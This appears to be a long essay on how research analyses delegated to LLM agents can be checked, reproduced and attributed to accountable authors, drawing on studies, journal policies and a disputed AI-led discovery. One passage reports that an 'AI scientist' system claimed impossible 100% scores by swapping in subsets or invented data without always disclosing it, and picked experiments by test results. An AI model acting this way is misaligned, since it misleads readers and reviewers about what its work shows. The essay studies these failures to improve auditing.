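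Readable models don't guarantee better decisions either. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see how a simple model calculated its price were better at predicting its estimates. But they were no better at following the model when doing so would have helped, and they were worse at noticing its large mistakes. The paper suggests that the extra information may have overwhelmed them. A person who can read a model may therefore still miss its errors, though this doesn't refute Rudin, whose argument is partly about experts who inspect a model carefully before anyone uses it.

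Explanations work better when they make an answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues gave people mazes to solve with an AI's help. On difficult mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when an explanation made the AI's route easy to verify. On easy mazes, the explanation made little difference because people could already check the answer easily.

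Changing when people see an AI's advice can also help them reject it when it is wrong. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people chose ingredients to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some versions of the task made people decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it or ask for it. People using these versions liked them less, but accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who received the suggestion and an explanation straight away.

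The school team could apply both ideas to its diaries. Reviewers could label an entry themselves before seeing the LLM's label, then look at the words that most affected the LLM's choice. If those words are "stayed in bed till eight", a reviewer can see within seconds that the LLM has probably mistaken a lie-in for low mood. Checking an agent's three-paragraph explanation of why it compared changes in mood scores would take her much longer, because she would have to work out what the other analyses would have found.

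## Records and tests that make a delegated analysis checkable

The reviewer has to run the other analyses to learn what they would have found, and she can't do that from the agent's explanation alone. A journal referee is in a worse position because he doesn't know what the team asked the agent or how many times.

### What an outsider needs

| Record | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| Data and code | Rerun the analysis and change one choice at a time |
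| Prompts | See whether the team asked for a test of the later start or for evidence in its favour |
| Model, exact version and settings | Repeat the steps that the LLM carried out |
| Discarded runs | Tell whether 1.5 points was the only result or the best of thirty |
| Log of decisions | Find out whether the agent chose to compare changes before or after it saw the results |

The record has to give the exact model version because a provider can reuse a model's name for a newer model. This problem occurred in the pipeline of *ForkSCOPE*, a system for mapping the choices in agents' analyses, and the pipeline now records the exact version at every call.

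Discarded runs are the hardest item to verify. A referee can rerun the code but can't confirm that the team never ran the agent from another account, so a log that the team keeps itself protects better against forgotten runs than against fraud.

### How much the logs help an auditor

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined "AI scientist" systems, which carry out a machine-learning study from hypothesis to finished paper. They tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, on an invented classification task that could not have been in either system's training data.

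In one test, 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data were deliberately made wrong, so a legitimate score should have been no higher than about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of 20 runs. It had sometimes replaced the data with a subset or with examples it made up, and its papers did not always disclose this.

Luo and colleagues also tested how the systems choose which experiment to pursue. Researchers are supposed to choose using training and validation data, and to look at the test data only at the end. Luo and colleagues gave each system five experiments, then reversed the ranking of their test results so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. They changed nothing else. The AI Scientist v2 never picked that experiment before the change, but picked it 49% of the time afterwards. This resembles p-hacking, and readers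 of the system's paper would see only the chosen experiment.

Luo and colleagues then asked a separate LLM to audit projects for four faults. For each fault, they used 200 projects, half of which had that fault.

| Fault | Auditor's accuracy with the paper alone | With the paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Test data leaked into training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
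| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selecting the best test results afterwards | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The auditor did about as well as chance when it had only the paper. With the logs and code, it caught 78% of the faulty projects but also flagged 30% of the sound ones. If one paper in ten had a fault, an audit of 1,000 papers would correctly flag 78 and wrongly flag 270. A journal could use such flags to decide which logs to read, but not to reject papers.

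The auditor was an LLM, so the figures don't measure how much logs help human referees. Luo and colleagues also inserted some faults by hand and edited the logs to match, and naturally occurring faults may be harder to spot. Still, the gap is large enough to support their recommendation that journals require logs and code with any AI-generated paper.

### Showing every defensible result

Rerunning the agent with the same prompt reveals only the choices that the agent happens to vary. In a *multiverse analysis*, researchers list the defensible options for each choice, run every combination and report all the results. The school team would publish its eight estimates, from 0.3 to 2.5 points, instead of the agent's single estimate of 1.5. Readers could then see that the finding depends on comparing changes in the mood score.

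In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) tested whether seeing alternative analyses changes what people believe. They asked 48 people for their opinion on a question, showed them an agent's analysis of relevant data, then asked again. Some saw a single analysis with an extreme result, while others also saw alternatives. Those who saw alternatives relied less on the extreme result and ended up closer to the middle of the range, although they found the task more demanding. People rarely thought of specific alternatives on their own. Showing nine analyses instead of three brought little further benefit, which is encouraging because ten choices with two options each would produce 1,024 possible analyses.

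The results of a multiverse analysis depend on which specifications the team lists. If the team added eight specifications with a mood measure too crude to detect anything, a real effect would look fragile. Readers also can't judge an effect by counting the results that support it, because several results can share the same bias. If dropping the missing pupils biases the estimate, half of the team's eight results have that bias. And if the team doesn't list a choice, such as how to score the questionnaire, a mistake in it affects every result and goes unnoticed.

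### Recovering the choices nobody listed

*ForkSCOPE* starts from the finished analyses instead of a list. It works as follows:

1. An LLM goes through each script and marks every line as part of a decision or as something else, such as loading a file. It then links the decisions to sentences in the written report.
2. It merges different descriptions of the same action into one *option*. Two descriptions count as the same only if swapping the actions wouldn't change what the analysis did.
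3. It groups rival options into a *fork* by asking whether one competent analyst could do both in the same script. Dropping the missing pupils and estimating their scores are rivals. Dropping them and adjusting for income are not, so they belong to different forks.
4. A person settles the cases that the LLM finds doubtful.

*ForkSCOPE* applied this method to 204 of Bertran and colleagues' agent analyses of the football data and to 19 scripts from the original human teams. It found 3,946 decisions, which reduced to 777 options at 317 forks. Of the decision points that analyses reached most often, 60% had no counterpart in the list that Bertran and colleagues had used. People who write such lists include the choices they expect, such as covariates and exclusions, and are unlikely to think of others, such as an agent switching off all warning messages.

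The comparison also shows why a referee needs the code. About 64% of the decisions in the agents' scripts appeared in their reports, compared with about 53% for the human teams. Agents may document their work better than people, but a referee who reads only the report still misses about a third of the agents' decisions.

Most forks hardly matter, since only 17 were both seriously contested and reached by at least a quarter of the analyses. How to estimate standard errors was the choice most strongly associated with whether an analysis found bias against dark-skinned players, but the recovered choices together predicted less than a third of the variation in that finding. *ForkSCOPE*'s viewer hides the direction in which each option moves the result, so that users can't choose a path to get the result they want.

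Repeated runs on identical input produced maps with between 281 and 317 forks. Across two complete rebuilds, though, every fork that more than ten analyses had reached in one also appeared in the other. Mapping this dataset cost $804. Nobody has yet tested whether the map helps reviewers.

*ForkSCOPE* can find an alternative only if at least one analysis used it. If all the agents compare final scores, for example, the map will show that choice as settled. Adding human analyses helps, because the map would then show a fork where people depart from a choice that all the agents make. However, there are only 19 human scripts, so many human alternatives may be missing.

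### How unusual a reported result is

A map of choices doesn't show whether a particular published result is typical. Miao and colleagues propose a measure of this, the *m-value*. A $p$-value describes how often new data would give a result at least as extreme if there were no effect. The m-value describes how often a different defensible analysis of the same data would give one. If $t_0$ is the reported result and $T$ the result of a randomly chosen analysis, then

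$$m = 2\min\{\Pr(T \le t_0),\ \Pr(T \ge t_0)\}$$

Miao and colleagues estimate it with what they call the *agentic bootstrap*. An LLM writes personas with opposing beliefs and a neutral one. Several agents run under each persona, and the system logs every specification they fit, not only those they report. A separate AI reviewer removes the seriously flawed specifications, and the rest serve as a sample of the analyses someone could have run. For the immigration question, this cost about $100.

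Suppose the school team's eight specifications are that sample. Only one gives 2.5 points or more, so a paper that reported 2.5 would have an m-value of $2 \times 1/8 = 0.25$. With thousands of specifications, m-values can be much smaller. One human analysis of immigration was so significant ($z = -12.2$) that sampling error could hardly explain it, yet its m-value was 0.03. Of the human results, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if researchers had picked their analyses at random from the agents' distribution.

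Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the m-value depends on which agents, personas and prompts produced the sample. When they rebuilt the sample with Codex instead of Claude Code, the two versions agreed on 93% of the results they classified as below 0.05. This suggests that the choice of agent had little effect, but two agents can overlook the same problems.

A typical result can also be wrong or fragile. The agent's 1.5 points has an m-value of 1, the highest possible, even though the finding disappears if the team compares final scores. The problem is worse when all the agents make the same mistake. Suppose the true effect is 2 points, but every agent compares final scores, so the sample contains only 0.3, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.3. A researcher who compares changes and reports 2.1 is almost exactly right, but her m-value is 0, which would make it look as if she had searched for an extreme result.

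### Data in which there is nothing to find

The tests above compare analyses with one another, so they can't detect an error that all the analyses share. Another test is to give the agent data whose right answer is known. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) does this by shuffling each column of a dataset independently, which destroys every relationship between the columns. An agent that still finds an effect is responding to noise.

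They also made changes that shouldn't affect a competent analyst, such as adding irrelevant columns, hiding the column names or stating a strong belief before the question. They ran the agent, GPT-5.2-Codex, with these changes 100 times on the real data and 100 times on the shuffled data. Each time, it answered a yes-or-no question on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes).

A "yes" has to pass two checks. The average answer on the real data must be significantly above 50, and the answers on real and shuffled data must overlap by less than 20%. Suppose the school team's agent answered like this:

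| Answer | Real data | Shuffled data | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Weak yes | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| Strong yes | 50% | 5% | 5% |

The overlap is the sum of the last column, 40%, so the agent would fail the second check even though its answer on the real data was usually yes.

Rewolinski and colleagues tested 11 published datasets. Five passed both checks, five failed both, and one passed only the first. For every dataset, including the six that failed at least one check, the agent answered yes in at least one run. A user who ran the agent once could therefore have received a confident answer that the data didn't support. The agent's own estimates of how stable its answers were gave little help, because they were only weakly related to how much the answers varied.

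The shuffled data also showed that the agent misinterpreted statistical significance in some runs, and that in others it tried several tests and wrongly relied on the one with the lowest $p$-value.

To compare the agent with people, three data scientists read the 29 human reports on the football data and scored their conclusions on the same scale. Of the human reports, 76% scored above 50, compared with 86% of the agent's analyses. The agent's scores clustered around 70 and 40, while the human scores were spread more evenly. The agent reached the popular conclusion somewhat more often, but this doesn't show that it was more accurate, since nobody knows the true answer. The football data are also well known, so the published results may have been in the agent's training data.

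The football data passed both checks, but that result depends on how "nothing to find" is defined. Rewolinski and colleagues repeated the test with comparison data containing a faint signal, enough to explain 1% of the variation in the outcome. The agent tended to say yes to those data too, so the football data no longer passed.

Shuffling the data can't reveal a mistake about what causes a real pattern. If the schools that volunteered for a later start were already better run, their pupils may have better moods for that reason. The pattern would appear in the real data but not in the shuffled data, so an agent that credited the later start would pass both checks.

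Planting an effect of known size in simulated data catches some of these errors. The team could simulate pupils whose mood scores fall by 2 points with a later start, and make the unhappiest pupils at the early schools stop answering. If the agent repeatedly reports a fall of about 1.2 points, the team has found a mistake that comparing the runs with each other would not have revealed. The test catches only problems that someone thinks to build into the simulation.

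### Preregistration when the analyst is an agent

A preregistered plan that would constrain a human analyst may still leave an agent a lot of freedom. When Miao and colleagues repeated their immigration experiment, they specified in advance the exact quantity every agent had to estimate. Agents with opposing beliefs still reached different results because they could choose the sample, covariates and model.

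The plan should therefore also fix those choices, along with the model version, the prompt, the number of runs and the rule for combining them. It should state what result will count as support, because in Alizadeh and colleagues' study, Claude Code's conclusions could reverse even when its estimates barely changed. Someone also has to compare the log with the plan, because agents don't always follow instructions.

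Registering a script is safer than registering a prompt. The school team could have its agent write the analysis code during the school year, test it on simulated data and publish a dated copy before the final questionnaires arrive. The agent would then have no choices left to make when it saw the results.

If the data already exist, the team could let the agent explore half the schools and run the finished script on the other half. This makes the estimate less precise. With 20 schools instead of 40, the standard error rises from 0.7 to about 1.0, and the chance of detecting a 2-point effect falls from about 82% to about 52%.

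When an LLM labels a study's data, researchers can try many prompts and keep the one that gives the result they want. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* proposes preregistering the study for a model that isn't yet available, so that nobody can try out prompts on it first. But since models share many of their errors, results from current models may still hint at which prompt will give the desired result.

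Preregistration doesn't correct a bad plan. A team that registers a comparison of final scores will carry out that comparison even if it is the wrong one.

### What expert reviewers add

Even a complete and honest record can document poor research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers about AI. For each question, the agents had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing time for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

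The agents did all the engineering, including reviewing the literature, fixing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results, and a single script reproduced every figure. An audit of the records would have found few problems, but the graders gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

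One agent had to find a way to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built for. It tried a few of the model's internal signals, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no internal signal would work. The grader called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agents also tended to abandon their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments.

AI reviewers had already noticed many of these problems, including the leap from a few failed signals to none. But they listed the fatal flaws among many minor ones, and the agents responded to all of these in much the same way, by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The experts helped mainly by recognising which flaws mattered most. They would probably have been less useful for finding coding errors, which a rerun or a second program can reveal with less effort.

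The graders may have been harsh, because they knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the same questions in their own way and were co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues published the graders' reviews so that others can judge. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, but two questions from one field are a small sample. A larger study would have been difficult, because each paper needs days of work from someone who knows the question well.

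## Who answers for a delegated judgement

Few papers receive days of expert scrutiny, so readers depend on authors to defend what they publish and to correct it if it is wrong. Suppose the school team publishes its agent's estimate of 1.5 points, and a statistician asks why the team compared changes in the mood score instead of final scores. The lead author signed a statement taking full responsibility for the paper, so she is *liable* for the claim, meaning she must correct or retract it and face any penalty if it is wrong. She is *answerable* for the claim only if she can also give reasons for the comparison, and her only reason may be that the agent chose it.

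A journal can make an author liable for a delegated judgement by requiring her signature, but signing doesn't give her the reasons for that judgement. Accountability requires both liability and reasons, because an author who is liable without knowing the reasons has a motive to avoid errors but is badly placed to notice them.

People also sign for work by human colleagues that they can't explain, as many of Hardwig's 99 physicists did. In *When disclosure rules are not enough*, Mirończuk (2026) discusses the philosopher Neil Levy's point that in large collaborations, often nobody can answer for the whole paper. Levy argues that if science accepts such papers, an AI's inability to answer for a paper is not enough to exclude it from authorship. Mirończuk would require each author to answer only for the claims in her own contribution. In a human team, the lead author can forward the statistician's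 letter to whoever chose the comparison. If an agent chose it, there may be no such person, and the agent's explanation may have little to do with how it made the choice.

### What journals, funders and the law require

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, gives four conditions for authorship in *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*. An author must contribute substantially to the research, help write or critically review the paper, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for all of it. Under the last condition, authors promise to make sure that someone investigates and resolves any questions about the work, and they can promise this without knowing the answers themselves.

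ICMJE excludes chatbots from authorship because they can't be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE, 2023) adds that AI tools are not legal entities and can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright. These additional reasons don't depend on whether an LLM understands anything, so a more capable model still wouldn't qualify. COPE holds the human authors fully responsible for whatever a tool produces and "liable for any breach of publication ethics".

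Both organisations also require disclosure. In January, ICMJE (2026) added the section *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* to its recommendations, which states that authors, reviewers and editors should disclose which tool they used and for what purpose. Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* supplies a model statement for AI used in preparing a manuscript. Authors name the tool and their reason for using it, then declare that they reviewed the output and take full responsibility. A team that checked every sentence could truthfully sign this statement and still be unable to defend the choice of covariates.

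*Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers*, in Times Higher Education, reports that the *Science* journals replaced their ban on AI-generated text with disclosure rules in November 2023. According to the commercial site Manusights, authors now have to describe AI data analysis in the methods section and name the model and its version, but they don't have to declare AI literature searches. A search can determine a team's research question, so readers may not learn about a use of AI that could narrow research.

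*Springer Nature Journal Policies* (2026) goes further and prohibits AI from "replacing scholarly judgement". But one example it prohibits is using an LLM to generate core research reasoning *without disclosure*, so it is unclear whether disclosed use is allowed. Manusights reports that journals in the publisher's Nature Portfolio allow AI-suggested analyses if a person verifies them and the authors disclose them. Verification could mean checking that the code runs correctly or justifying the choice of analysis, and the school team might have done only the first.

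Public bodies have mostly left these questions to researchers and publishers. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines on generative AI in research, first published in 2024, make researchers responsible for their results and recommend disclosing substantial uses, such as interpreting data, reviewing literature or developing hypotheses. The EU's AI Act exempts systems built and put into service solely for scientific research. The exemption doesn't cover a general chatbot, but the Act's duties fall mainly on the company that provides the chatbot and don't oblige the school team to justify its covariates.

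Funders' rules on AI deal mainly with grant applications. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health barred its reviewers from using generative AI to critique proposals. In 2025 it announced that it would not treat proposals substantially developed by AI as the applicants' original ideas. Neither rule covers what a team delegates after it receives the grant.

### Standards that require reasons

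Some reporting standards require authors to justify their choices as well as list them. In 2024, 19 researchers from several disciplines published one such standard, REFORMS, a checklist for studies that use machine learning. Its 32 questions cover a study from its design to the limits of its conclusions. Authors have to explain why they chose a particular population and type of model, and why each input is legitimate for the task. Developers of COVID-19 detectors that relied on X-ray markers would have had difficulty answering the question about inputs.

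RAISE, a set of recommendations on AI in evidence synthesis, applies similar principles to systematic reviews. Cochrane and three other organisations that set standards for such reviews endorsed it in 2025. Under RAISE, reviewers remain responsible for the decision to use AI. They have to report any use in which AI makes or suggests judgements, and should justify that use by showing that it doesn't undermine the review. If the school team used an LLM to screen abstracts, it would need evidence that the LLM works on education studies, not just on medical trials.

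These two standards could make authors answerable, but both are based on expert agreement, which doesn't show whether they prevent errors. An author can also have her model write her answers to questions about it.

### Whether authors comply

Very few authors disclose AI use. In a 2026 study that Mirończuk summarises, He and Bu found that about 70% of the journals they examined had policies on AI. But of the papers published since 2023 whose full text they analysed, only about 0.1% explicitly disclosed AI use. The share rose from about 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. They also found no significant difference in the growth of AI-assisted writing between journals with and without policies.

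Surveys suggest that use is far more common than disclosure. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists and found that 81% had tried chatbots in their research and 20% had adopted coding agents. These figures are for people rather than papers, come from a company that sells such tools, and are a year newer than the latest disclosure rate. Many undisclosed uses also break no rule, because several publishers exempt language editing. But even if only 10% of papers had involved a use that their authors should have reported, a disclosure rate of 0.43% would mean that fewer than 5% of those papers complied.

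Some authors may not know the rules. Kennesaw State University's *AI Disclosure Requirements in Research and Publishing*, a guide for researchers, still described *Science* as completely banning AI-generated text after the journal had dropped its ban.

Others may fear the consequences of disclosing AI use. In an experiment by Niszczota and Conway, 402 American laypeople read about a researcher who had delegated part of a project either to an LLM or to a doctoral student. They trusted the researcher less if the LLM had done the work, and expected the results to be less accurate. Participants didn't know how the researcher had checked the output, and journal editors might react differently. In 2025 Schilke and Reimann reported 13 experiments, set mostly outside science, in which disclosing AI use made people less trusted. Trust fell further if someone else exposed the AI use.

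Suppose disclosure costs an author $d$, through lost trust or a harsher review, and being caught hiding it would cost her $L$. If the chance of being caught is $q$, staying silent is cheaper whenever

$$qL < d$$

If being caught hiding AI use harms an author 20 times as much as disclosing it, a purely self-interested author will disclose it only if the chance of being caught is above 5%. Severe penalties therefore achieve little without detection. According to Library Learning Space (2025), COPE's new retraction guidelines include undisclosed AI use and uncertain accountability among the grounds for retracting a paper. But Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, consider disclosure impossible to police, and detectors of AI text can't show who chose an analysis.

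Sanctions are more practical when outsiders can easily see the offence. Jimenez and colleagues describe the preprint server arXiv's decision to penalise authors whose papers contain unchecked AI errors, such as invented references.

Experience with older reporting checklists suggests that enforcement matters. In 2019 Hair and colleagues published a randomised trial of ARRIVE, a checklist for animal experiments. The journal *PLOS ONE* asked some authors, but not others, to submit a completed checklist. None of the 762 accepted papers in the trial reported everything on the list. The request clearly improved reporting of only one item, how the animals were kept, from 52% of papers to 74%.

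Nature's journals had better results with a shorter checklist that their editors enforced. A study published the same year checked whether papers on live animals reported randomisation, blinding, sample-size calculations and exclusions. No paper in Nature's journals reported all the relevant items before the checklist, but about one in six did afterwards. Papers from other publishers hardly changed. The comparison wasn't randomised, and most papers still fell short. The European Association of Science Editors' *Recommendations on the Use of AI in Scholarly Communication* (2024) urges journals to monitor compliance with their AI policies and report the results regularly, which would at least show whether the policies have any effect.

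### Showing how an output entered a judgement

Even perfect disclosure would not show that an author can defend her claims. Mirończuk argues that she needs *authorial warrant*, the ability to understand, justify and defend the claims in her contribution without treating a model's output as sufficient justification. What matters is how she used the output. If she lets an LLM's reading list decide which evidence counts, for example, she has delegated a judgement and needs to check it in a suitable way. Mirończuk proposes the following checks and questions:

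| Delegated task | Suitable check | What the author should be able to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | Compare the versions | Do I accept any change in meaning? |
| Searching the literature | Read the cited sources | Why does this literature matter? |
| Programming and analysis | Test the code against reference data | Can I explain the procedure? |
| Interpretation | Consider other interpretations | Can I defend this one without relying on the model? |
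| Choosing a method | Prepare a defence of the choice | Why does this method suit the question? |
| Framing the question | Reconstruct the assumptions | Is this still my research question? |

Mirończuk's proposal doesn't require the author to be able to do the work herself. A biologist can defend an AlphaFold prediction by citing the evidence that AlphaFold is reliable for proteins like hers, so the proposal is compatible with reliabilism. The school team has no such evidence for its agent's choice of covariates and would have to defend that choice with reasons drawn from the study itself.

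*ForkSCOPE* recovered an average of about 18 decisions from each analysis of the football data. If each decision took ten minutes to justify, one analysis would need three hours, which is reasonable for a study that took a year. But if an agent ran 100 specifications in 15 minutes, justifying each specification from scratch would take months. The team could reduce the work by concentrating on choices that change the conclusion. Its decision to compare changes in the mood score therefore deserves a much fuller defence than the adjustment for family income.

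Mirończuk presents the questions as a guide for researchers, not a new form to submit. This limits the bureaucracy, but a referee can't tell whether the authors considered them. If the answers were compulsory, an LLM could write them. Mirończuk suggests having authors answer questions about their evidence, assumptions and methods live, without a model's help.

Live questioning is already normal in doctoral examinations but would take journals and conferences a lot of time. If two people had questioned an author of each of the 22,977 papers in AAAI's AI-review programme for 15 minutes, it would have taken nearly 11,500 person-hours. Questioning a random 2% would have taken about 230. The chance of being selected might encourage other authors to prepare. However, an author who is nervous or speaking a second language could do badly despite understanding the work. Mirończuk acknowledges that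 nobody has tested whether these proposals work or are fair.

The burden also depends on the system. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot scientist that studied yeast genes in the 2000s. Adam represented its competing hypotheses in logic, chose experiments that could distinguish between them and updated each hypothesis's probability. Its operators could therefore explain its choice of experiment by identifying the hypotheses the experiment would distinguish. Operators of an LLM agent often have to work out a justification afterwards.

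### A disputed discovery

A dispute that began in September 2026 shows what can happen when outsiders can't trace who made a judgement. On 23 September Anthropic, which develops Claude, announced that its AI agents had found an unusual biological system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents spent 21 hours searching DNA data for interesting examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for one of these enzymes. Anthropic said its scientists had given only high-level direction.

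Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They hadn't published their findings but had shared drafts and analyses with Claude while using it for their work. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, adds that Mestre is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that includes the enzymes. The reporters reviewed messages and other materials that seemed to show that Claude was extensively involved in his research.

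Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, the company acknowledged that earlier research had identified the enzyme, but claimed credit for recognising the pattern beside it. Mestre says his group had found the pattern more than a year earlier.

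| Possible explanation | Records that would help to test it |
|---|---|
| The agents found the system with little guidance | Complete prompts and logs |
| Anthropic's scientists guided the search towards it | Prompts, reasons for choosing the example enzymes, and any earlier runs |
| Mestre's unpublished work entered Claude's training data | Records of the training data |

Mestre told CNN that he couldn't show that Anthropic had taken his work, and that he thought human guidance was the more plausible explanation. The scientists had given the agents five example enzymes, but their report didn't include the exact prompts. Publishing the prompts and logs could help settle how much guidance the agents received, but it couldn't rule out the use of Mestre's work in training, because a model that had learned about the system earlier might produce much the same log.

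Most disclosure rules are meant for authors who hide their use of AI. Anthropic prominently announced its use of AI, and the dispute is partly about whether it understated the human contribution. A record of who made each judgement would therefore have to cover people as well as tools.

Other biologists can examine the DNA pattern regardless of who found it first, although nobody has yet established what the system does. The dispute matters more for interpreting the discovery. If the agents and Mestre's group found the pattern independently, each finding supports the other, and the agents' success is good evidence of what they can do with little guidance. Both conclusions are weaker if one finding depended on the other.

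Uncertainty about this has already had practical consequences. Mestre is ending his projects with Claude, and Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, expects many scientists to hesitate before entering unpublished results into such tools. They may hesitate even if Anthropic's account is accurate, because they can't check it.

### Measures for whole fields

An author may pick a topic because the data were easy to get and still be able to defend every choice in the paper. Reducing narrowing therefore requires changing what institutions reward. Requarth (2026) argues in *AI won't fix a broken system* that researchers choose safe projects because funders and universities judge them on publications, citations and grants, and that AI helps them produce more of the same. Jimenez and colleagues, who want to develop AI scientists, reach a similar conclusion and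 recommend that funders support unconventional methods and independent replications, and track how varied the methods in their portfolios are. They report that few funders do this.

Funders could pay for data on neglected topics, such as the wages that pupils lose when school ends later. Hill and Stein's finding that AlphaFold drew researchers towards neglected proteins indirectly supports this idea. But new data also attract researchers who use the same AI tools, so a topic might get more attention without a greater variety of methods.

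Longer grants might help with topics on which data take years to collect. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds scientists for several years and tolerates early failure. In 2011 Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared biologists funded by the institute with similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary government grants. The institute's scientists explored more new directions and produced more highly cited papers. The study predates current AI tools, and because the institute chose its scientists for their promise, the comparison can't fully separate the effect of the grant from that of selection.

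Fields could also keep some research free of AI. In the earlier example, thirty teams that all relied on similar LLMs were equivalent to only 1.9 independent teams. If ten of them worked without AI, and each of those ten had errors that correlated at 0.1 with every other team's, the figure would rise to 3.3. The gain would be smaller if the ten teams made larger errors without AI.

Such teams would also preserve a basis for comparison with agents. Researchers could tell that agents had settled on one method for the trading data only by comparing them with human teams that had analysed similar data without agents. No one appears to have tested a policy of reserving research for people, and it would be as hard to enforce as disclosure.

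Messeri and Crockett's case for diverse teams also rests mainly on correlations, such as the link between scientists' backgrounds and their choice of topics. These correlations don't show that a diverse team will resist an AI tool's suggestions. A funder could test this by randomly assigning some teams a member with direct experience of the problem, such as a former pupil who worked after school, and comparing the questions the teams choose. The new member would probably make more difference if she joined before the team asked an LLM what to study.
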